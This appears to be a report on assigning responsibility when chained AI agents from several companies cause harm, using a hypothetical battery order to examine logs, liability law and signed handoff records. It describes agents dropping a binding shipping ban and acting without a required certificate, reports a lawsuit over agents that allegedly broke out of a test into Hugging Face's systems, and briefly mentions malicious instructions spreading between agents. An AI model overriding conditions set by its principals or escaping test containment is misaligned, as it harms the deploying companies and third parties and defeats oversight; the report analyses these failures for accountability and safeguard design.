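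A restored copy of a test environment can behave differently from the original even when it looks faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each, with no language model involved. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on its vendor's servers. If so, investigators have to compare success rates over many runs.

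In tests by Chen and colleagues, re-runs raised step accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Their method mostly replayed single steps, and they scored it against experts' labels, so a re-run that revealed a cause the experts had missed would have counted as an error.

Finding the cause is harder when the agents belong to different companies. The procurement firm can re-run B, but it can't restore C to its state on the day of the order. The supplier may have changed C's model since then or added the missing certificate to its files, and a test on the live system could place a second order. The first verdict depends on whether C would have obeyed the full condition. Only the supplier can test this, and it has an interest in the result.

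### Four logs of one order

All four companies could keep careful logs and still be unable to work out what happened.

| Company | In its log | Missing from its log |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A's instruction, with the full condition | Everything B did with it |
| Procurement firm | A's instruction and B's "certificate to follow" | C's search for the certificate |
| Supplier | B's message, the failed search and the booking | A's original condition, and D's duty to check |
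| Freight company | C's booking and the skipped check | The manufacturer's condition |

These records aren't linked automatically. If the companies use A2A, B and C share one task identifier, C and D share another, and only C's log connects the two. If the manufacturer gave the freight company its own order number, the freight company might find no match. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. In this case, no single organisation's log contains the whole cause.

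Each log also supports a different account. An investigator with only the supplier's log would find no ban on shipping and could reasonably suspect B. The procurement firm could reply that its message mentioned a certificate and that C shipped without one. The freight company's log would suggest that C had left the certificate out of the booking. Luo and colleagues' method requires comparing a step with requirements and inputs that may be in other agents' records, which an outside investigator lacks.

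When logs are partial, suspicion probably also shifts towards the company that kept the best records, because it is easier to hold a company responsible for a mistake in its own log than for one that somebody has to infer. This is reasoning, not a measured result. If the supplier stores C's reasoning, an investigator can read that C found no certificate and booked the lorry anyway. If the procurement firm stores only final messages, the investigator cannot see why B changed the condition, and "certificate to follow" may look like a fair summary of what the manufacturer wanted.

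Investigators may also suspect whoever acted last. The inspectors found the packs on the freight company's lorry, so an inquiry would naturally start with D, and it might end there once someone found the skipped check. Research on single-operator systems gives this some support. Zhu and colleagues report that models which judge steps by their content tend to blame later ones. StepFinder is built to favour earlier steps, and removing that preference lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. But the tendency varies between models. In the study by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 usually named a step that came after the largest loss, while the two GPT-6 judges named earlier steps slightly more often than later ones.

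Nobody appears to have tested how missing records from one company affect a verdict. The benchmarks assume a single observer with a record of every agent. Chen and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because they treat attribution as a job for developers repairing their own system. Even the "partial" records in Who&When contain every agent's output. The manufacturer would have less than that unless the other three companies cooperated, so its chance of tracing the seizure to the right step is probably lower than the published accuracy figures.

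## Who is responsible for the harm

Suppose the four companies pool their logs and agree that B weakened the ban on shipping, C booked a lorry after finding no certificate, and D skipped the check that would have kept the packs in the warehouse. The companies can still disagree about who should pay for the seized packs and the idle factory.

A company can be responsible for harm in the sense that it helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, is able to explain it, or has to pay for it.

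| Company | Part in causing the seizure | Duty to prevent it | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Gave a correct instruction and relied on others to follow it | To choose its procurement firm with care | What it asked for |
| Procurement firm | B weakened the ban | To pass on its client's terms | How the wording changed |
| Supplier | C booked the lorry without a certificate | To ship batteries lawfully | Why C went ahead, if it stored C's reasoning |
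| Freight company | D collected the packs without checking | To follow its own rule about papers | That the check did not happen |

Who pays depends on contracts and law, so it may not follow from the other three. The manufacturer gave a correct instruction but bears the loss first, because its factory has no batteries. An insurer may pay for harm it did not cause.

### Many hands and the nearest human

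The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the whole group.

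Four companies deploy the agents in the battery order, four vendors supply them, and up to four other companies may have developed the models. With complete logs, however, responsibility for the seizure is fairly easy to assign. Three agents made identifiable mistakes, and either C or D alone could have prevented the seizure. The supplier could claim that it did not know about the manufacturer's ban, but its own agent had information that the certificate was missing.

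The misread delivery date fits Thompson's problem better. The packs arrive late, but B and C both read the date reasonably, and no agent did anything its deployer would clearly call a mistake. The best criticism of the two companies is that neither made sure they agreed on what the date meant.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different danger, that people will blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from accidents and the news coverage of them, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

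In the battery order, the lorry driver is the human nearest to the seizure. Blaming a driver who never saw the messages and had no reason to suspect missing papers would be a clear example of what Elish describes. It would be a weaker example if the driver had ignored a checklist that included the certificate, because the driver would then have had real control over whether the packs left.

A person added as a safeguard can end up in the same position. Suppose a manager at the procurement firm must approve 200 of B's orders in an eight-hour day, each from a one-line summary. The manager has less than two and a half minutes per order, and the summary for this order reads "certificate to follow". The manager's approval adds little protection, although it gives the firm someone to blame.

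A company, such as the freight company here, could also absorb the blame in this way, though this stretches Elish's idea, which is about people. The freight company deserves less sympathy than its driver because it chose to use D and can charge for the risk.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Someone might argue that a chain of agents leaves nobody responsible at all:

1. A company is responsible for a harm only if it could foresee and control the events that led to it.
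2. No company could foresee or control everything that happened between A's instruction and the seizure.
3. The agents cannot be responsible, because they own nothing and owe no legal duties.
4. The companies never formed a group that could be responsible as a whole.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

When a chain of agents from different vendors causes harm, courts cannot order today's agents to pay, and no company controlled the whole chain. Reid and colleagues aim to identify who can act on each risk in a multi-agent system, but they acknowledge that some risks fall to no existing actor.

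The argument fails mainly because responsibility does not require control over the whole chain. A careless driver is responsible for hitting a cyclist even if the cyclist was also careless and the driver could not have predicted who would be on the road. The freight company did not need to know about B's message to foresee that collecting batteries without checking their papers could cause harm. Each company chose to let an agent act for it even though it could not see how the other agents worked. That choice weakens the excuse that the outcome was a surprise, though it doesn't make the company responsible for everything that follows.

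A court can hold several companies liable for the same loss without finding that they acted together.

The argument still partly holds in cases like the delivery date, where perhaps nobody was at fault. But the absence of fault doesn't settle who pays. If the law does nothing, the loss stays with whoever suffered it first, and that is as much a choice about who pays as any other rule.

### What each rule encourages

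One answer is to hold each deployer liable for what its agent does. The deployer decides what work to give the agent, what the agent may do without approval and which other agents it may deal with, so liability encourages the deployer to make these decisions carefully. But a deployer can't retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's software. It can only demand a better product or change vendors, and a small deployer may have little influence over its vendor.

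Another answer is to make the vendor pay when its agent is defective. Vendors can often prevent errors more cheaply than deployers can, because one improvement protects every customer. Suppose seizures cost $50,000 each and happen once in 1,000 orders, an average of $50 per order. If a vendor spends $100,000 on a safeguard that prevents 90 per cent of them, it recovers the cost after about 2,200 orders across all its customers, which may be more than any single deployer handles. But a vendor can't supervise how each customer uses its agent, and it may respond to liability by raising prices or blocking connections to other companies' agents, including useful ones.

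A third answer is joint and several liability. The injured party can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. This helps a victim who cannot work out which agent failed, and it leaves the companies, which have more of the evidence, to argue over their shares. It also gives each company a reason to avoid partners that might be unable to pay their share. However, a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for all of it if the others are bankrupt or otherwise cannot be made to pay.

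How the companies divide a loss also affects whether they try to prevent it. Suppose the freight company can prevent 90 per cent of seizures with a check that costs $20 per order and saves $45 per order. The check is worth doing, and the freight company has reason to do it if it bears the whole loss. But if the four companies split every loss equally, the check saves the freight company only $11.25, so it does better by skipping it. Dividing the loss according to fault restores the incentive, but requires evidence of what each agent did, which is the hardest evidence to get.

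### Contracts made by software

The manufacturer's losses are commercial, so contracts will usually decide who pays for them. In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to bind another. Here, the manufacturer's legal agent is the procurement firm, and B is software that the firm uses. Whether the manufacturer must pay for 4,000 packs therefore depends largely on the authority it gave the firm or appeared to give it.

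The contract can be valid even if no person read the messages, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract without anyone reviewing their actions. Under the Act, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. If the manufacturer and supplier had agreed that C would send every quantity back to the manufacturer for confirmation, and C skipped that step, the manufacturer would have a good argument for cancelling the order for 4,000.

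The United Nations trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This exception probably would not cover the order for 4,000 packs, because the quantity gave the supplier no reason for suspicion, but it might apply if B had ordered four million.

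In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on a dispute over trades between two companies' programs. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led its software to trade with B2C2's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges examined what its programmer knew when writing the program, which would always behave as written. That test is hard to apply to C, because its developers could not have known what it would write to B.

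Vendors' terms can leave a deployer with most of the loss. Business software contracts commonly limit compensation to the fees paid over some period and exclude lost profits. If the procurement firm pays $500 a month for B and the limit is one year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000 from the vendor, while the 3,600 unwanted packs cost $360,000 at $100 each. A vendor can also try to exclude liability for harm that begins with another company's agent, which would cover much of what can go wrong in a chain. Such terms normally bind only the vendor's customer, so they would not normally limit a claim by the manufacturer, which has no contract with B's vendor. But without a contract, the manufacturer may have no claim against that vendor at all.

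### Wrong information from a company's own software

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned one company's chatbot, not a chain of agents. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022 while booking flights after a grandmother's death. Its answer indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but a page linked from that answer stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

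The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this as "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, which could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money.

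Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. A customer could hold the airline to the chatbot's answer without finding out which model or vendor had produced it. This supports making the deployer responsible for its agent, at least to people who deal with the agent directly.

The reasoning is harder to apply to a chain of agents. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, whereas the manufacturer never dealt with the freight company. Reliance would also be harder to prove between businesses. The supplier might claim it relied on B's "certificate to follow", but C had already searched the supplier's files and found no certificate.

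In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling in that case a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. The tribunal's treatment of evidence may prove as useful as its remarks about chatbots. Air Canada's defence based on contract terms failed because the airline did not produce them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

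### Injuries and defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by one day. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. Member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

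The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so an agent's vendor counts as a manufacturer. But it would not compensate the manufacturer in the battery example for the seizure. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive does not cover property used only for work, or financial loss that does not result from one of these harms.

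Suppose instead that a pack overheats on the lorry and injures the driver. If the pack was defective, the driver can claim against its maker. They might also claim against C's vendor by arguing that people are entitled to expect a sales agent not to ship batteries when it has information that a safety certificate is missing. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the agent, so C's vendor can't assume that every message C receives will be complete and correct.

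The vendor could reply that the harm came from the content of some messages, and that information is not a product according to the directive's introductory recitals. The driver could answer that C is software and caused harm by booking the lorry. The driver's argument seems stronger against C's vendor than against B's, because B only wrote a misleading message.

The model inside C may count as a component. If it is defective and makes C defective, the driver can claim against both the model's developer and C's vendor. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. C's vendor would probably not be liable for defects in B. Under the European Union recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, and accepting A2A messages from anyone only makes a connection possible. C's vendor could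 be liable if it presented B as part of its own product.

If several companies are liable under the directive, the driver can claim the full amount from any of them. Neither a mistake by someone else, such as D's failure to check the papers, nor a contract that excludes liability reduces the claim. The company that pays can then pursue the others. The exception is a small software company that supplied the defective component, if the company that built it into a product agreed by contract not to claim the money back.

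These rules mostly do not cover the deployers. The supplier would count as a manufacturer if it had built C for its own use, put its own name on C as the maker, or substantially modified C without the vendor's consent. Otherwise, the driver would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof that the supplier was at fault.

Under the directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the driver has shown that the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the driver only has to show that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The driver does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

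These rules help less when the evidence is spread across several companies. They cover evidence at the defendant's disposal and leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the driver sues only C's vendor, the directive gives no right to see the procurement firm's logs. A vendor that never kept logs has nothing to disclose. The recitals partly address this, since a court should presume a defect if the product lacks logging that another law requires.

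### The AI Act's duties between suppliers

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. An agent that orders batteries would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also mainly sets duties for companies, enforced by fines, rather than giving injured people a way to obtain compensation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current rules on responsibilities along the value chain for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the vendor, must have a written agreement with any company whose AI system, model or tool it uses in its system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. The original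 provider must then cooperate, which since an amendment in July 2026 explicitly includes passing on known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

These rules may not cover an agent that another agent finds on the web. If the vendor of a recruitment agent builds in another company's agent to check applicants' references, the two companies need a written agreement. If the recruitment agent instead finds a reference-checking agent on the web and sends it a task, there will be no agreement in advance, and it is unclear whether the second agent is part of the high-risk system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than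 the roles fixed in the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also allows fines for companies that fail to cooperate with a new provider or to make the required agreements. The delay also affects injured people, because a missing log can't support a presumption of defect until a law requires the log.

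The European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims against deployers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. The product liability directive does not fill these gaps for businesses, so if the battery order goes wrong without injuring anyone, the companies still depend on their contracts and on national law.

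### Proposals and a lawsuit in the United States

Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would place more liability on AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

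Rules like these would extend liability beyond the deployer to the model's developer. That could help the injured driver, who has no contract with any developer. C's booking of a dangerous shipment looks like an action that harmed a third party, but B's softened message harmed the driver only because C and D acted on it. A court would still face the difficult question of whether the developer of B's model should be liable for what two other companies' agents did next.

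On 16 November 2026, California sued the developer OpenAI under existing law over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The case concerns agents that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had not accepted any work from them, so there was no handoff.

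The lawsuit is still relevant to the claim that nobody is responsible when agents behave unexpectedly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state has yet to prove these allegations. It is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and asks for court orders, repayment of any profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law.

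California's case concerns how OpenAI built and supervised the tests, so it does not depend on showing which of the 700 agents did what. OpenAI ran all 700. In the battery order, four companies each ran one agent, so a claimant alleging poor supervision would have to prove it separately against each company.

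## Handoff records, signed logs and agreements between organisations

The four companies could settle the battery dispute more easily if they had agreed in advance how to prove what B had authority to order, what C accepted and what each agent did next. Some of these preparations would also have stopped the mistakes from spreading. Companies already use digital proof of identity and authority for logins and, in early trials, for agents' payments. Most measures that deal with the contents of a task are still proposals.

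### Identifying the other agent

B first needs to verify that it has reached the supplier's agent. Under A2A, B finds C's network address on C's Agent Card. An attacker can copy the card and change only the address, so that the order goes to the attacker's agent. Version 1.0 of A2A therefore specifies how a company can sign its card. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card since the company signed it.

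Ghumare warns that a valid signature does not establish identity. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key, so the procurement firm still has to find out who owns the key and decide whether to trust that company with the order. On a shared platform, the operator can vouch for the keys. Elsewhere, according to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Websites had a similar problem until a service called Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free.

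Credentials are also hard to withdraw. Without a central provider, a company that loses control of its key has no reliable way to warn everyone who might accept it. Short expiry periods limit the damage, but an agent that works for weeks then has to renew its credentials repeatedly.

A2A's Python and JavaScript toolkits can already sign and check cards. It is unclear how many companies use them for this.

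### Proving what the agent may do

An agent that is who it claims to be can still exceed its authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving authority with three digital tokens. One identifies the person delegating the task, and another identifies the agent. The person signs the third, the delegation token, which records what the agent may do for them and when that permission expires. It can also include an address where others can check whether the person has revoked it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one service through another and give apps limited access to their accounts.

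The limits in a token have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. Software can enforce "at most 400 packs of this model", but "order what the factory needs" leaves B to decide how many packs to order. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a person's instructions into strict rules, which the person would then approve. They did not test how reliably models do this, leaving that for later work.

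To stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens based on Macaroons, a 2014 design in which anyone holding a token can add a restriction but nobody can remove one. Suppose the manufacturer lets A order 1,000 packs a month, and A lets B order 400. The token's authentication code changes with each restriction:

s₀ = H(k, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "at most 1,000 packs a month")

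s₂ = H(s₁, "at most 400 packs in this order").

Here k is the manufacturer's secret key and H is a one-way function, so nobody can work out s₁ from s₂. A gives B the two restrictions in readable form together with s₂. B can add a further restriction by calculating s₃, but it cannot remove the limit of 400 because it does not have s₁. Checking a Macaroon requires k, so C would have to ask the manufacturer whether the token is valid. A newer design called Biscuits uses public keys, which would let C check the token directly.

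The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a research system that combines Macaroons with automatic selection of the permissions a task needs. The cryptography stops those permissions from growing, but it cannot check whether they were correct to begin with. If A mistakenly gives B a limit of 4,000, the token will protect that limit as well as it would a correct one.

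A limit on each order also doesn't stop B from ordering 400 packs from each of two suppliers. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks an agent's authority each time somebody relies on it. The protocol deducts the order's cost from the total the agent may spend, then issues a single-use credential. This would also have helped the buyer of server hardware whose agent checked its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. However, no order can go through while the manufacturer's authority records are offline.

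B also has to prove its authority to a supplier that may never have dealt with the manufacturer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a method for this that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has worked on. An agent exchanges a token from one organisation for one that another organisation accepts, and the new token still identifies the original user. However, there is no standard format for recording a whole chain of delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at the US standards agency, NIST, and industry guidelines both treat this as a gap that blocks business adoption.

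Payments are further along. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, took over the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) from Google in 2026. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an AP2 mandate is a signed credential that records what a user has authorised an agent to do. A hash ties the mandate to the contents of the transaction, so changing an order from 400 packs to 4,000 would invalidate the mandate. Version 0.2 lets an agent pay with no person present, under instructions the user authorised beforehand. In July, *AP2* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Lumar, still described adoption as "early pilots".

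A payment mandate covers only part of the battery order. If C ships 400 packs without a certificate, the payment can still go through because the amount is correct. Tomašev and colleagues noted in February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2, that AP2 could not check the quality of the work, hold money until a condition was met or recover a payment afterwards.

### Draft standards at NIST and the IETF

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026), describes a possible NIST project. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on topics that included auditing and non-repudiation, which means preventing a party from later denying what it did. The project would adapt existing standards and, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*,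 examine logs that trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the authority. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), written for a November conference session on NIST's next steps.

A more detailed IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), explains how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents. Its authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The July draft was intended as guidance, not a mandatory standard. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own version.

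The IETF also considered a broader working group on communication between agents, tools and people, with identity as one of its topics, but Forkast reports a vote of 124 to 38 against the proposed scope. The FIDO Alliance has separate groups working on how people delegate actions to agents and on payments by agents. Their chairs come from companies such as Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa, so competitors are writing some of these rules together.

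### Agreeing on terms and testing together

Proof of identity and authority would not have prevented the misunderstanding about 12 March. Reid and colleagues recommend preventing such misunderstandings with an agreement among all participants that defines terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment".

The companies can then test whether their agents follow the definitions. A2A already has tools that check whether an agent sends and receives messages in the correct format, but a correctly formatted message can still contain the wrong date. In a joint test, the companies would send made-up orders through all four agents and compare what D receives with what the manufacturer asked for.

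Rare faults take many tests to find. If one order in 100 loses the ban on shipping along the way, 100 test orders have a 63 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. The companies would need to repeat the tests whenever a vendor changes a model, because the old results may no longer apply.

Joint tests could also expose trade secrets. A supplier that watches B negotiate hundreds of times may learn how high B will bid. The companies can reduce this risk by using invented prices and by sharing results but not their agents' reasoning. Reid and colleagues report that several groups are building shared test environments, but that the methods are still under development.

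### The record that B could have sent

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends giving handoffs a fixed structure that includes the task, the work already done, relevant items from memory and the reason for the handoff. Each format should have a version number so that the receiver can reject a message that does not fit. None of the four fields is specifically for binding conditions, so an agent could fill them all in and still leave out the certificate.

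For the battery order, a fuller record might look like this:

| Field | What B sends to C | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 400 packs at the factory, ready for production on 13 March | A's instruction |
| Latest arrival at the factory | 12 March 2027 | A's instruction |
| Ban | Do not ship | A's instruction |
| What ends the ban | A transport safety certificate on file | A's instruction |
| Who must supply it | The supplier's compliance office, by 9 March | B's proposal |
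| If it is missing | Keep the packs in the warehouse and tell the manufacturer | A's instruction |
| B's authority | Up to 400 packs; B may not waive the ban | Manufacturer's signed token |
| Uncertainty | B assumes a three-day journey but has not checked | B's estimate |
| Open duties | C books transport and passes the ban on unchanged; B confirms to A that the certificate exists | B's proposal |

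C can use the source column to see which statements it can question. It can replace B's guess about the journey with better information, but it needs the manufacturer's permission to change the arrival date. Bishop and colleagues point out that the recipient of an ordinary summary cannot tell which facts are supported by system records and which rest on one worker's memory.

C then accepts the order, asks a question or refuses. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents acknowledge the terms in a structured form before either commits. An acceptance should include C's plan, much as I-PASS has the receiver restate the main tasks. The plan might be to file the certificate by 9 March, send the lorry that day and deliver on 12 March. Tomašev and colleagues would also add a field to A2A tasks for the evidence the sender will require, and a receiver that could not provide it would have to decline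 the task. For this order, the evidence could be the certificate.

The record does not stop all three faults, and how much it protects against them depends on whether C also receives the relevant part of the manufacturer's instruction, signed by the manufacturer.

| Fault | B's record alone | B's record with the signed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| B writes 4,000 instead of 400 | Gets through if nothing else contains the right quantity | C's software can detect the mismatch and reject the order |
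| The ban becomes "certificate to follow" | Less likely, because the ban has its own field, but B can still fill it in wrongly | C's software can detect B's change; D can detect a change by C if it also receives the instruction |
| C takes 12 March as the shipping date | The field specifies arrival, and C's plan would reveal a late delivery | Same as with B's record alone |

The manufacturer's token in the table of fields also contains the limit of 400, so checking it would reveal the wrong quantity even without the full instruction. Neither document helps if A makes the mistake before the manufacturer signs. C's software also has to enforce the ban by blocking the booking, because a model can fail to follow even a clear instruction.

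Agents may fill in such records carelessly. A language model can easily write "none" in the uncertainty field every time, and a supplier that wants sales may set up its agent to accept every order. Fields that software can check are harder to fill with empty phrases, since a certificate number that the issuing body recognises is much harder to invent than the words "certificate confirmed". Hospital staff stopped using a handoff form they found burdensome, so it makes sense to keep the record short and require it only when the stakes justify the effort.

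Confidentiality is a harder objection, because A's instruction may include the highest price the manufacturer will pay. The manufacturer could sign the price separately from the quantity, date and ban, so that B can forward those three without revealing the price. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing personal data with placeholders, which separate software fills in with only the details a recipient may see. Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show C that its price is within the manufacturer's limit while hiding the limit. These proofs require extra computation and time, which may be too much for a simple order.

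Restoring the four fields that describe the condition worked in a simulation by Sun and colleagues. However, nobody appears to have tested the full record between companies, with a signed instruction and formal acceptance.

### What a signature proves

Suppose B writes 4,000 in the record and the procurement firm's software signs it. The valid signature proves that somebody with the firm's key committed to an order for 4,000 packs and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the manufacturer wanted that many. Reid and colleagues similarly note that a signature on a log record shows that a company vouched for the record, but not that the recorded action took place.

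This still settles some disputes. The procurement firm cannot claim that the supplier added a zero, and the supplier cannot deny receiving the ban if its signed acceptance includes the ban. But if C signs an entry stating that the certificate is on file, the signature is valid whether or not the certificate exists.

A signature also does not prove when a company created a record. The supplier could rewrite its log after the seizure and sign the new version. To prevent this, each company could send the others a hash of its log every day. If the supplier later changed an entry, its log would no longer match the hash. But neither a signature nor a hash would reveal that an entry was never made, for example if C did not log its failed search for the certificate.

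### Following the order through four logs

Hashes can also connect the companies' records. B's record could include the hash of A's instruction, C's acceptance could include the hash of B's record, and C's booking with D could include the hash of that acceptance. An investigator could then follow the order from A to D and find where the ban changed, even though the companies use different task numbers.

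Reid and colleagues propose a similar system in which each company signs its own part of a shared audit trail. It would need a common way to identify agents and a log that no participant can secretly alter. Kang and Diponegoro found that A2A does not provide such a log, although companies could build one as an extension. In May 2026, engineers proposed an IETF working group on auditing agents, whose plans included ways to carry audit information between systems.

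Companies can exchange hashes of their log entries during normal business and disclose the relevant entries only if something goes wrong. This protects prices, customers' details and the agents' reasoning, but it relies on each company to keep the full entries and produce them when asked.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement for companies that do not want to reveal their suppliers. B would check C's work and send A a signed report, so A would need to monitor only B, perhaps with a third party certifying B's checks. This would be a poor way to find B's own mistakes. If B had weakened the ban, it could honestly report that C had followed B's instructions.

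Provenance labels would help trace a mistake to its source. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, an established method in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label as the data moves. If C's record of 12 March had a label pointing to A's instruction, C could look up what the date meant. Software can easily keep a label on a data field, but a model may drop it when rewriting a message.

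They also recommend having software paraphrase agents' messages to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents, which could conflict with this recommendation. Paraphrasing might disrupt an attack, but it could also turn "do not ship" into "shipping normally requires a certificate". Companies that use this defence should exclude binding conditions from the paraphrasing and pass them as separate fields for software to check.

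### Time to cancel

Reid and colleagues propose clearance periods, during which people can intervene before an agent's commitment becomes final. C could set the packs aside for a day before booking the lorry, so that a manager at the manufacturer who received C's acceptance would have time to notice the order for 4,000 and cancel it.

Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $360,000, the price of the 3,600 unwanted packs, and a one-day wait lets somebody catch half of these mistakes. The wait saves an average of $180 per order, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. It saves nothing if nobody reads the acceptances. South and colleagues note that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without proper review, so the wait should probably apply only to large or unusual orders.

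A buyer could also abuse a waiting period by reserving packs from five suppliers and cancelling four of the orders at the last minute. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also make honest corrections more expensive.

Tomašev and colleagues propose another waiting period after the work is done. The receiver would deposit money before starting, and the sender could challenge the result within a set time by depositing a matching amount. If software could not resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents would decide what happened to the money. B could then dispute C's claim that a task was "completed", which A2A gives it no way to do. But deposits would tie up money on every order, and a small supplier might not be able to afford them.

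Businesses already use cancellation periods and deposits in ordinary contracts. Their use in handoffs between agents is still a proposal.

### Incident reports and dispute rules

After the seizure, the freight company knows that inspectors stopped its lorry, but the procurement firm may never learn that B's wording contributed to it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements require companies to share reports of such incidents. A useful report would include the original condition, each changed version and the result, but could leave out prices and names. The companies could then check whether their agents had made the same mistake on other orders.

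Companies have reasons not to report errors, because a report could damage their reputation or help someone sue them. An agreement that bars participants from using the reports against one another might encourage honesty. But it would be unfair to also bar outsiders, such as an injured driver who never signed the agreement, from using the reports in their claims.

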